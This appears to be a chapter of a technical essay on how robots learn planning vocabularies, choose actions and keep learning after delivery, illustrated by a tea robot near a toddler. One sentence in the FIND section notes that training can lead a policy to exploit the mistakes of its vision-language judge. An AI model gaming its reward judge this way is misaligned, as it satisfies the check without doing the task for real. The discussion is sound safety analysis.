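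*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) uses checks instead of a score. A vision-language model receives one demonstration, a description of the task and the names of the available actions, and writes the whole PDDL description. A parser checks the grammar, a planner checks that a plan exists, and the robot tries the plan in simulation while the model compares what happens with the demonstration. The model corrects any errors these checks find. Across six household and engine-maintenance tasks with ten trials each, 93.3% of trials ended in a plan that matched the demonstration, compared with 78.3% when a vision-language model reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself. Without any of the corrections, PDDL-ART's rate was 55%.

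Some of these tasks need a predicate that no single photograph could show. In an oil change, the cap is on the engine at both the start and the end, so a goal that requires only that the cap be on is already met before the robot moves. The description also needs a predicate such as "the cap has been opened once". Kamale and Berenson also mention UniDomain, which composes a more general PDDL description from a dataset of demonstrations, whereas their own method describes only the task it was shown.

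### A distinction that costs nothing to lose

These methods all score a predicate by how much it helps to predict, plan or repeat the robot's tasks, so none of them rewards a distinction that matters to people but makes no difference to those tasks. This is an inference from how the methods work. The experiments above did not test it, and their tasks involved bottles, drawers, blocks and engine parts but no bystanders.

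Suppose the tea robot's engineers record 300 deliveries on weekday mornings, when the family is out and the hallway is empty. One candidate predicate, `person-in-path`, is false before and after every trip. Adding it doesn't help predict anything in the recordings, so the first factor in Liang and colleagues' score doesn't rise. The third factor falls because the set has one more predicate, so the best-scoring set leaves `person-in-path` out. A score based on planning effort gives no reason to keep it either, since the planner finds the same trips without it. SkillWrapper would never propose it, because no pair of runs differs in whether a person was there.

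Without the predicate, the planner cannot take the person into account. Let α(*x*) be the set of facts about situation *x* that the robot's predicates can express. Suppose *x* is the empty hallway and *x′* is the same hallway with somebody kneeling to tie a shoe. If α(*x*) = α(*x′*), the planner gets the same input in both cases and has no basis for choosing differently. Even Stern and Juba's cautious learner can't keep "nobody is in the path" as a precondition if the robot has no predicate for it.

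Recording some trips with people in the hallway may not be enough. If the robot squeezes past them and delivers the tea, the trips count as successes and there is still nothing for the predicate to explain. If people block the way and trips fail, adding a predicate does improve the score, but "the path is blocked" is sufficient, and that applies equally to a laundry basket. Li and colleagues' robots learned to push aside blocks that obstructed a task. A tea robot that had learned to push baskets aside could plan to do the same to a toddler if "the path is blocked" was the only predicate it had for either.

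Another problem with Shah and colleagues' measure is that it favours small regions that many runs pass through, such as "close to the cup". The region "at least a metre from any person" covers most of the house, so dividing by volume would give it a low score even if every recorded run kept that distance.

How much harm a missing predicate does depends on the robot's skills. Anathema Device's driving skill had a path planner that kept its arm from hitting the cupboard, and a home robot's driving skill would presumably brake for a person whether or not the robot has a predicate for people. So the missing predicate need not cause a collision. But without it, the robot can't plan ahead to wait in the kitchen, go round the other way or put the tea down first, and it may end up stopped with a hot cup above somebody's head.

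Some indirect evidence suggests that vocabularies do shrink to what the task needs. The clearest case is the missing symbol for the bottle in the cupboard, because Konidaris and colleagues could explain exactly why the robot didn't need it. Yang and colleagues observed that SkillWrapper invents predicates mainly to explain when skills can start, since an effect usually needs representing only if another skill depends on it. No later skill depends on whether the floor behind the robot is wet, so that effect would usually be left out. ReSYNC's learned skills are narrower still, because each one receives only the features of the two objects involved in the original failure. Li and colleagues list the loss of relevant context among the method's limitations. For example, the drawer-pulling skill would receive no information about a person standing beside the drawer.

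### Keeping people in the vocabulary

The most direct remedy is for designers to supply the predicates about people and exempt those predicates from selection. This fits the existing systems quite well, because ExoPredicator and ReSYNC both start with some predicates from their designers, and ReSYNC keeps its earlier predicates as it learns new ones. Designers would again have to foresee what matters, but a list of predicates about people is much shorter than a list of everything in a kitchen.

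A robot can keep a predicate and still lose its meaning because, as Li and colleagues found, learned classifiers can drift. When a robot learned to push a block away from the hammer, it sometimes nudged the drawer too, and the classifier for "the drawer is open" began to make errors in positions missing from its training data. In a block-stacking test, retraining the old classifiers on new data raised success on new tasks from 47% to 84%. Retraining requires recordings in which the predicate is sometimes true and sometimes false, so for `person-in-path`, somebody has to put people, or convincing simulated ones, into the training runs. A safety filter that relies on the same classifier would have the same errors.

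Designers can also change what counts as failure. ReSYNC relies on the robot to detect failures, such as collisions in the simulator. If carrying a full cup within half a metre of a person counted as a failure, `person-in-path` would help explain the differences between good and bad runs, and the score would favour it. I find this more promising than exempting predicates by hand, because the classifier and the action models would learn from the same examples. But it covers only the harms that designers list, and a reward learned from people can also leave harms out.

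A second reply is that predicates now come with names. A vision-language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, and could well suggest "someone is in the way" if shown a crowded hallway. But SkillWrapper prompts the model only for a predicate that distinguishes a particular success from a particular failure, and any suggestion must still score well enough to be kept. A predicate's name may also fail to match what its classifier detects. If the hammer recordings had been the only ones, a program could have given the label "the drawer is open" to a classifier that actually detected the hammer in an open drawer, and nobody could have told from the label. Kamale and Berenson warn that a vision-language model judging predicates can report things that aren't there, and can then introduce errors into parts of a description that were correct.

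Readable names do at least make it practical for a person to review the vocabulary before the robot uses it, because a page of PDDL is far easier to go through with them than with labels such as `symbol12`. Anathema Device's symbols had labels of that kind, and to find out what one meant, the researchers averaged 200 sample states drawn from it into a picture. Kamale and Berenson note that learned abstractions can be hard to inspect and revise, and that when a plan fails, it may be unclear whether a predicate, its classifier or the order of the actions is at fault.

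Even so, a list of predicates doesn't show a reviewer what is missing from it, such as `person-in-path`. It would be better to test the robot with pairs of situations. The reviewer shows it an empty hallway, then the same hallway with somebody kneeling in it, and checks whether any predicate changes its value. If none does, the planner will treat the two situations alike, however sensible the predicates' names are. The reviewer still has to think of the pairs, but can do that by watching how people use the house, without reading any PDDL.

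## How does a robot learn to choose its next action?

A planner checks preconditions using predicates such as `person-in-path`. In many recent robots, a trained network picks the next step instead, and it may have nothing that corresponds to a precondition. Designers can have a language model suggest steps and weight each one by the robot's chance of carrying it out. They can also have a learned model choose among learned skills, or train a single network to turn camera images directly into movements.

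### Weighing a language model's suggestions

People have written a great deal about making and serving tea, so a language model trained on their text can list sensible steps. But it has no information about this kitchen or this robot. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the example of a spilled drink, for which a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that can't use one. Their system, SayCan, therefore limited the language model to a fixed menu of skills and multiplied two numbers for each skill *k* with description *d*:

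score(*k*) = *p*(*d* | *i*) × *p*(success | *s*, *k*)

The robot scores each of its skills using two numbers. The language model gives *p*(*d* | *i*), the probability that the skill's description *d*, such as "pick up the cup", is the right next step for the instruction *i*. The second number is a learned estimate, based on the camera image, of how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state *s*. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds its description to the list of steps so far and scores every option again, until "done" scores highest.

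The success estimates came from reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total reward is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), which equals the probability of success. Three people watched a video of the robot alongside the instruction, and the attempt counted as a success if two of them agreed that the robot had done the job.

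Suppose the tea robot is in the kitchen with the full cup in its hand. Two guests are half blocking the hallway, and a toddler is on the playroom floor, a little to one side of the robot's route. With invented numbers, three candidate skills might score like this:

| Candidate skill | Language model | Success estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the sofa through the hallway | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
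| Go to the sofa through the playroom | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Wait in the kitchen | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The robot sets off through the playroom with the hot tea. Neither factor measures whether that is acceptable. SayCan's language model received only the instruction and the steps so far, so it couldn't take the toddler into account. The success estimate does depend on the camera image, but the toddler isn't in the way, and the robot gets the same reward for reaching the sofa whether or not it takes care around people.

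A designer could multiply in a third number for acceptability, but a high number elsewhere in the product can make up for a low one. If a classifier gave the playroom trip 0.8 for acceptability and the hallway trip 1, the playroom trip would still score higher, 0.216 to 0.20. A precondition would rule out the playroom trip regardless of the other numbers.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions on a wheeled robot with one arm, in an office kitchen and in a replica of it where the robot had practised its skills. In the replica, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and completed 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, the share of correct sequences in the replica fell to 67%. The gap was widest for requests that depended on what the robot had already done, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might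 or might not be holding it (64% with the estimates, 18% without).

SayCan also had trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. This matters because many prohibitions are also phrased as negations. The problem was a weakness of 2022 language models, and even then, having the model write an explanation before scoring the possible actions helped.

### A learned model in charge of learned skills

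In newer systems, the model that picks the next skill also receives camera images, and its makers may train it specifically to pick skills. eWeek's *Flexion Reflect v1.0 Shows Why Humanoid Robot Software Matters* describes one such system, from the Swiss company Flexion. A vision-language model at the top tracks progress, picks the next tool and replans when necessary. Below it are a vision-language-action model and skills learned through reinforcement learning, while another controller handles balance. According to Jacobs, in *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages*, the top model learns the order of steps from videos of people doing everyday tasks, and the robot practises the movements in simulation.

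In *Why complex multi step tasks are the hardest problem in humanoid robotics*, Rudin reports an internal test of a 16-step task at Flexion, which he runs. Ready-made vision-language models never completed the task, even with careful prompts and examples. A controller trained only by supervised learning, on examples of what to do, completed it 38% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 90%. If the steps were equally hard and independent, these rates would correspond to 94.1% and 99.3% success per step, so a small gain at each step makes a large difference over a long job. Rudin doesn't give the number of trials, and he notes that the system works within a defined set of tasks.

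Flexion optimises for completing the whole task. If a tea robot were rewarded only for delivering the tea, a top model that cut through the playroom would score higher than one that waited for the guests to move.

Google DeepMind splits the work in a similar way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a model that plans the steps, calls software tools and leaves the movement to a separate vision-language-action model. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* notes that the company had trained the July 2026 generation of these models specifically on every task shown in its video. That generation reached 92% on tasks such as handling a light bulb but still struggled to tie bin bags, according to XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*.

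*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version in November. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid robot running it took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026). On more than 200 laboratory tasks, success rates were 30 to 100% higher than with earlier versions, depending on the task. All these figures come from the company, and nobody outside it has checked them. Kanishka Rao, a director there, expects the last 4% to be difficult, and Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, says developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a wide range of tasks (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*).

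A language model that oversees a robot's decisions can also refuse a request. In this system, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon has that role, and DeepMind tested it on commands that disguise something dangerous. Infobae reports that it resisted 99.5% of them, while UA.News puts the figure at 98.8%. But refusal doesn't help with a harmless request, such as one for tea, where the danger lies in how the robot carries it out.

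Another feature, which reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts, comes closer to that case. DeepMind reports a 43% increase in safely completed tasks when people were nearby, but Infobae gives no starting rate. If the increase is relative, it could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%, a difference that would matter greatly around a toddler.

### From camera image to movement in one network

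A vision-language-action model can also do the whole job by itself. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

π(*A*ₜ | *o*ₜ), with *A*ₜ = (*a*ₜ, *a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁).

Here *o*ₜ contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. The output *A*ₜ is an "action chunk", a short sequence of the next *n* movements.

Engineers start with a vision-language model that has already learned from web images and text. They train it further on recordings of robots controlled by people, and usually train it again for the particular robot and tasks. This is learning from demonstrations on a large scale. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its model π0 on about 10,000 hours of recordings, more than a year of continuous robot operation.

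Chunks reduce the build-up of small errors. Suppose picking up the cup takes 20 seconds at 50 movements a second. A policy that outputs one movement at a time makes 1,000 choices, and each could move the arm a little further from anything in the recordings. A policy that outputs chunks of 50 movements makes only 20 choices.

Chunks also make up for slow networks. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a rate of only 6 outputs a second for OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters. But with chunks, the robot moves for a while based on an old image. If it drives at half a metre per second and finishes a one-second chunk before using a new image, it can travel half a metre after a toddler steps into its path. Running only the first part of each chunk shortens the delay, but the network must then produce chunks more often.

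The network also needs a way to represent several good movements at once, such as reaching round either side of the kettle. RT-2, an early vision-language-action model from Google, divides the range of each movement into bins and outputs bin numbers as if they were words, so each bin has its own probability. Many current models use flow matching instead. Training takes a demonstrated chunk *A* and a chunk of random noise ε, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

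*A*′ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

The network *v* learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration by minimising the average of ‖*v*(*A*′, τ, *o*) − (*A* − ε)‖². To choose an action, the robot starts from fresh noise and changes it in a few small steps, each in the direction the network predicts. Some starting points produce a path round the left of the kettle and others a path round the right. If training went well, few produce a path into it.

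Kadam and Parsa note that most of these models use only the images from the current moment. If the toddler has just crawled behind the armchair, the model chooses its next chunk of actions from images that don't show the toddler. Some newer models store selected earlier images to deal with this.

Imitation has one advantage over a hand-written description. If the people steering the robot slowed down whenever a child was near, the policy could learn to do the same without anyone defining `child-at`. It can't learn this if no children were present during recording, and even if they were, it might associate slowing down with the wrong cue.

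### What an engineer can inspect

The three designs differ in how much of a decision a person can see before the robot moves:

| Design | What goes in | What is learned | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with success estimates | Instruction and steps so far; camera image for the estimates | Both scores and the skills | The menu of skills, and both scores for every option |
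| Learned model in charge of skills | Instruction, camera images, progress so far | The choice of skill and the skills | Which skill or tool it calls next |
| Single vision-language-action model | Instruction, camera images, joint readings | Everything from image to movement | The movements, and any intermediate step the network writes out |

With SayCan, an engineer could have seen the playroom's scores of 0.30 and 0.90 before the robot set off and worked out which one to question. A learned top model may show only that it chose the playroom.

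Much depends on what passes between the levels. Kadam and Parsa describe hierarchical models in which the upper level produces an intermediate result *z* and the lower level turns it into movement:

π(*A* | *o*) = π_low(*A* | images, joints, *z*) × π_high(*z* | images, instruction)

If the robot's intermediate plan, *z*, is the sentence "carry the cup through the playroom", a simple program can check the route and stop the robot before it moves. The sentence "carry the cup to the sofa" is just as readable, but it leaves out the route, so the program can't check it. Some models draw a path instead, and one called MolmoAct lets a person edit it. In what Kadam and Parsa call dual-system models, the slow part passes the fast part a set of numbers, which people can't read as they would a sentence or a drawn path.

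A robot can write out its steps in readable form without becoming less capable. In one experiment that Kadam and Parsa review, researchers trained OpenVLA to write out its plan, the next subtask and the positions of objects before acting, and its success rate rose by 28 percentage points without additional robot data. But the written plan helps people inspect the robot's choices only if its movements follow the plan.

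### Results in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the American company Figure published tests of its model Helix 2.5 on a humanoid robot in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the rules. Tidying meant putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy, and the four corners of a folded towel had to meet within an inch. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety.

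Helix 2.5 completed 56% of the trials after pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. An otherwise identical model without this pretraining completed 9%. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports that the pretrained model completed 237 of 420 attempts and the other model completed 8.3%.

The comparison is informative because both models had the same design and training data for the three tasks, and the evaluators didn't know which one they were watching. It tests transfer to new homes and objects but not to new tasks, since the robot had practised all three elsewhere. Gulf News notes that the results have had no independent peer review. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

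Counting safety interventions as failures makes the 56% success rate harder to reach, but it also groups near-collisions with badly folded towels. Someone deciding whether to let the robot into a home with a toddler would want to know how many of the 183 failures were near-collisions.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) makes the broader claim that its model can do tasks absent from its training data. The company's examples include using new kitchen appliances and folding laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry recordings. It calls these the "first signs" of recombining skills to solve new problems. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers through a test programme, which should make such claims easier to check on other people's robots.

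How well a robot copes also depends on what is new. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a page about the company's 2025 model, reports separate progress scores for different kinds of novelty. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the job required new movements. If the tea robot scored similarly, different wallpaper in the kitchen would hardly affect its performance, but a cup with an unfamiliar kind of lid might make it do worse.

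### Is more data enough?

Roboticists disagree about whether data alone will make robots dependable or whether engineers must keep building in structure such as planners and separate layers of control. The journal *Science Robotics* published a debate on the question in 2025.

The best evidence that data helps is Figure's comparison, because only the pretraining changed. Kadam and Parsa also cite LingBot-VLA, a model that kept improving as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Learning has already replaced some engineered parts. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and whole-body movement that learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion and from practice in simulation. The company says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

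The kind of data matters, though. When Physical Intelligence removed different sources from the training data of its model π0.5, it found that recordings from other robots and other places were important for performance in unseen homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Recordings of robots are slow and expensive to make, which helps explain why Figure instead collects videos of people through a phone app and wearable cameras. Леви reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it takes less than five hours to add 10,000 hours of video, as much as the whole robot dataset behind π0. A robot learns less from an hour of a person folding towels than from an hour of a robot folding them, but videos of people can be collected much faster.

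Supporters of engineered structure can point to evidence, reviewed by Kadam and Parsa, that some learned models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Learned policies can also struggle with long jobs. When Ahn and colleagues gave 101 full instructions directly to a policy trained by imitation, without the language model to divide them into steps, it completed none. That policy was far weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Both sides can cite Flexion's more recent test, because the rise from 38% to 90% came from more learning inside a system that engineers had divided into layers.

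Structure can also be physical. BMW used an earlier Figure robot for ten months in 2025, and it moved more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 hours. According to Market Business News, BMW's account of the pilot also describes additional safety barriers and partitions. A family can't partition the living room every time a robot delivers tea. If DeepMind's 96% success rate carried over to a home, a robot delivering ten cups a day would still fail once every two or three days.

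On present evidence, learning from data seems to work better than engineered rules for movement and for coping with new surroundings, while robots still rely on layers designed by engineers to do long jobs dependably. Success rates aren't the only reason to keep some of that structure. A single network might one day deliver tea more reliably than any layered system, but its designers couldn't guarantee that the robot would keep hot tea away from the child just by putting that rule in the instruction or adding examples of it to the training data.

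## What changes when a robot keeps learning after delivery?

Designers who can't guarantee that a robot will keep hot tea away from a child can still test it. They might send it through a mock living room a thousand times with a doll on the floor and count how often it comes too close. If the robot keeps learning in the customer's house, however, its network will soon differ from the one they tested, and the results may no longer apply.

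Learning after delivery is useful because recordings of the robot's own attempts cover the positions its mistakes lead to, which demonstrations mostly miss. But a policy that simply copied those recordings would learn to repeat the mistakes, so the training has to separate the good moves from the bad ones.

### Marking each move as better or worse

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence did this with a method called RECAP. They begin with a vision-language-action model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and train it further on demonstrations of one task. Then they go through these steps, once or several times:

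1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. Engineers train a second network, the value function, on all the data for the task so far. From the current camera images, it predicts how much longer the robot will need.
3. A program uses these predictions to mark every action as better or worse than expected.
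4. Engineers retrain the policy on all the actions, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input.

In use, the robot's software always sets that extra input to "better".

The reward at step *t* is

- 0 if the attempt ends there in success,
- −*C* if it ends there in failure, where *C* is a large number,
- −1 at every other step.

For a successful attempt, the rewards still to come therefore add up to roughly minus the number of steps left. The value function *V* predicts this sum. The "advantage" of an action compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next *N* steps (50 in this stage of training):

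*A*ₜ = (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + *V*(*o*ₜ₊ₙ) − *V*(*o*ₜ), with *n* = *N*

Suppose the tea robot is reaching for the cup and the value function predicts 900 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 820. The robot has taken 50 steps and the prediction has fallen by 80, so the advantage is −50 − 820 + 900 = 30. If the robot had gripped the cup badly and the prediction had fallen only to 890, the advantage would have been −40.

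A value function helps to trace a failure to its cause. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π\*0.6* (2025) gives an example from coffee-making. A robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle will struggle later to fit it into the machine. The mistake was the grip, and a good value function's estimate falls as soon as the robot makes it.

An action counts as "better" if its advantage exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts passed. For folding T-shirts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they raised it so that only about 10% passed. An operator's corrections always count as better, which assumes that operators correct well.

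With *I* for the mark and ℓ for the instruction, training minimises the average of

−log π(*a* | *o*, ℓ) − α log π(*a* | *I*, *o*, ℓ).

The policy learns from the first term what the robot and its operators did overall, and from the second how the better actions differed from the worse ones. In practice, the engineers hide the mark 30% of the time instead of choosing a value for α.

A made-up example shows why asking for "better" works. Suppose the robot has gripped cups by the handle half the time and by the rim half the time, and the program marked 60% of the handle grips as better but only 20% of the rim grips. Handle grips then make up 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%, of the grips marked better, so a policy asked for "better" uses the handle 75% of the time. Engineers can also strengthen this shift. One setting would raise the 75% to 90%, but Amin and colleagues warn that high settings can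 make the robot's motions overly aggressive.

### What the practice achieved

The test robot was a pair of fixed arms with three cameras. Its tasks had strict limits:

| Task | Counts as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Double espresso on a commercial machine | Every step done, with no critical mistake such as a spill | 200 seconds |
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked | 200 seconds |
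| Varied laundry | A button-up shirt, one of the hardest items, folded and stacked | 500 seconds |
| Cardboard box | Box folded, labelled and stacked | 600 seconds |

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the same model before it had practised. On espresso and varied laundry, throughput (successes per hour) more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. These results don't fit Physical Intelligence's announcement that the espresso success rate also more than doubled. If espresso failures fell by about half to below 10%, the robot was already succeeding most of the time before it practised.

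For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised throughput by 50%. Boxes took more data, with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round, so a factory that had installed that update would have had a slower robot. After the second round, throughput reached twice its original level.

RECAP can also remove a specific fault. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers counted those attempts as failures. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

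### A robot that picks its own practice

RECAP needs people to label attempts, take over when something goes wrong and put everything back for the next try. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) remove much of that work with FIND, a system described in *Find Something You Can't Do*. They used a one-armed robot at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The eight tasks come in pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer, or hanging the mug up and taking it down. The robot can usually start another task from whatever state the last attempt left the table in.

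Before each attempt, a vision-language model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra) receives a picture of the table and works out which tasks are possible. A program then chooses one of them at random, favouring tasks the robot fails more often. If *p* is the share of successes in the last 20 attempts at a task, the task's weight is 1 − *p*, with a small minimum so that no task is dropped. If three possible tasks had success rates of 90%, 50% and 30%, their chances of being chosen would be 8%, 38% and 54%.

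The same vision-language model then compares pictures taken before and after the attempt and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. This number is the reward used to update *p*.

The main network, a version of π0.5, never changes. A small network learns a correction Δ*a*, and the robot can carry out

*a* = *a*₀ + αΔ*a*,

where *a*₀ is the main network's movement and α limits the size of the correction. Another learned component, the critic, estimates how well each version would turn out. The robot uses the corrected movement only if the critic's estimate for it is higher by a set margin.

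Over five runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people watching separate test attempts. In a representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and people had to step in 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had pushed objects together so that they were hard to separate, and in two it had put something out of its own reach. An average of one rescue every 12 minutes is tolerable in a laboratory but probably too frequent for a family.

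Fang and colleagues also compared the model's judgments with human labels on 100 pairs of pictures. GPT-5.6 Terra matched the human labels on all 100, and four other models matched them on 95 to 98. A perfect score on 100 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, which would mean around 14 wrong rewards in 456 attempts. The pictures also show only the scene before and after each attempt. If the tea robot swung a full cup over the toddler's head on its way to the sofa, the pictures would still show a successful delivery.

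The judge is therefore part of the robot's design. If engineers replaced GPT-5.6 Terra with the model that agreed on 95 pairs, the robot would learn from different rewards, even though nobody had changed its arm or its policy. Training can also lead a policy to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Learning with the weights fixed

Freezing every weight in the network might seem to keep the robot as the engineers tested it. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, show that it needn't. Their policy has a further input, a memory *C* of what the robot observed and did in earlier attempts and what reward it received:

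π(*A*ₜ | *o*ₜ, ℓ, *C*ₜ)

The robot's network is trained beforehand on "learning histories", which are series of attempts arranged from clumsy to skilled. To make one kind of history, an operator lets the robot work alone at first, then takes over for the first third of each attempt, then for two thirds, and finally for nearly all of it. A network that learns to continue such series also learns to improve as its memory fills up.

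In one experiment, a robot had to put a power adapter "into the plate" when the table held both a green plate and a yellow plate. Only the reward after each attempt indicated which plate was right. Across 44 runs, the robot succeeded more often after receiving that feedback. A tea robot could learn which of two mugs somebody prefers in the same way, without retraining.

The evidence from other physical tasks is more limited. When the robot had to put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate, unmodified π0.5 succeeded in 21 of 45 runs. VLRLA succeeded in 19 on its first attempt and 28 on its fourth. On 12 simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 50.9% to 63.4%, compared with 60.0% for a method that retrains the weights.

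A test with an empty memory covers only the robot's first attempt. After a month in a house, the same weights can produce different behaviour because *C* has changed. An engineer can, however, clear the memory. Shi and colleagues also copied a memory from one simulated run into another with a different starting arrangement. On a task with a bottle, initial success was about 70% with the copied memory and 55% without it. A company could copy a useful memory to its other robots in the same way, but anything harmful in the memory would be copied too.

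### Adapting to a changed body

A robot can change even without new experience of a task such as making tea, because its gears wear and its fingers bend. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a way to keep walking after damage. Before the robot went into use, a program simulated millions of ways of walking and stored about 13,000 good ones in a map, arranged by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. When damaged, the robot tried a promising gait from the map, measured its speed and revised the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones. It repeated this until a gait reached more than 90% of the best speed the map still predicted.

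In separate tests, Cully and colleagues shortened one of a walking robot's legs, cut the power to one, removed one and removed two. The robot typically took about a minute and eight trials to recover. Its new gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard gait on the damaged robot.

The method never diagnoses the damage, which saves time and requires fewer sensors but leaves an engineer with no record that a leg is missing. Trial and error is also less acceptable when the robot is holding something hot, so a tea robot with a bent finger shouldn't try eight grips on a full cup.

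The alternative is for the robot to revise its self-model, its record of what its actions require and achieve. This record partly covers the body, including where the hand will be at given joint angles. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) point out that general programs for control and navigation can use a self-model, whereas changing the policy directly works best for well-defined tasks. They cut a soft robotic wrist with scissors, melted parts of it and repaired it with glue. Their program started with a set of predictions of the forces on the wrist, each for a different pattern of damage. It used a few seconds of new data to find the best weighting of these predictions, which reduced its prediction loss, a measure of error, by 90% without retraining a network.

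*Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) lists damage, joint faults and wear among the reasons why hand-made body models get worse over time. A learned model can be more accurate from the start. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) used images, joint readings and a few measured hand positions to learn where a real arm's joint axes were. The learned model predicted the position of the arm's end with a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a standard model even after calibration. The learned geometry is explicit, so an engineer can check it. This is useful because, as Chen and Tan warn, a model can fit the images well and still get the geometry wrong.

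It is harder for a robot to learn a model of its own body from camera images in a home than in a laboratory. An earlier method relied on white backgrounds, and *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) reports tests of a way to make it work with clutter and noise. When people are in view, the robot also has to work out which body is its own. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid robot does this by comparing each body's shape with its own joint angles. It can then use the resulting self-model to plan movements that avoid collisions. A mistake could be dangerous, because a planner that treated somebody's arm as part of the robot might not try to avoid it.

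### Which robot did the engineers test?

Suppose the tea robot came too close to the doll on 2 of its 1,000 test trips. After an update, that result is still informative only if the update left the relevant behaviour alone. The methods differ in how much they can change:

| Method | What changes | What supplies the reward or measurement |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | The policy's weights | People's labels, plus the time taken |
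| FIND | A small network that corrects the policy | A vision-language model comparing two pictures |
| VLRLA | The memory of past attempts | A reward passed to the policy |
| Cully and colleagues' method | The predicted speed of each gait | The robot's estimate of its own speed |

FIND limits its correction so that each movement stays close to what the unchanged network would have done from the same position. This helps anyone who has tested the original network. But a small change in a movement can have a large effect. For example, a difference of two centimetres can put a cup on the edge of the table.

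RECAP has no such limit, and its reward could train the robot out of a good habit. Suppose the people who gave the demonstrations slowed down near children, and the robot learned to do the same. The value function then predicts a slow trip whenever a child is in view. If the robot happens to keep up its speed on one trip, it finishes sooner than predicted, the program marks the faster movements as better, and the next version slows down less. People could prevent this by labelling such trips as failures or by correcting them. This is a prediction from the formula, since none of the tasks that Amin and colleagues measured involved a bystander.

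Robots that learn separately may also come to behave differently. Fang and colleagues' five runs began with the same network and the same tasks, and their final success rates had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence of real divergence, because chance alone could produce a spread of up to about 3.6 points if each rate averages the last 20 outcomes on each of eight tasks. Robots in homes could diverge more, since all five runs used the same kind of table, while homes differ in their furniture, their people and what those people reward. Two tea robots with the same success rate could also behave quite differently around children, in which case testing one would reveal little about the other.

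### Updates from the company or learning in the house

A company can collect recordings from many robots, retrain the network on its own computers and send every robot the same new version. The customers' robots don't change between releases, so engineers have time to test each version and can withhold one that does worse. For example, they could catch a fall in throughput like the one in box folding after RECAP's first round. But if the tests miss a fault, it reaches every home at once.

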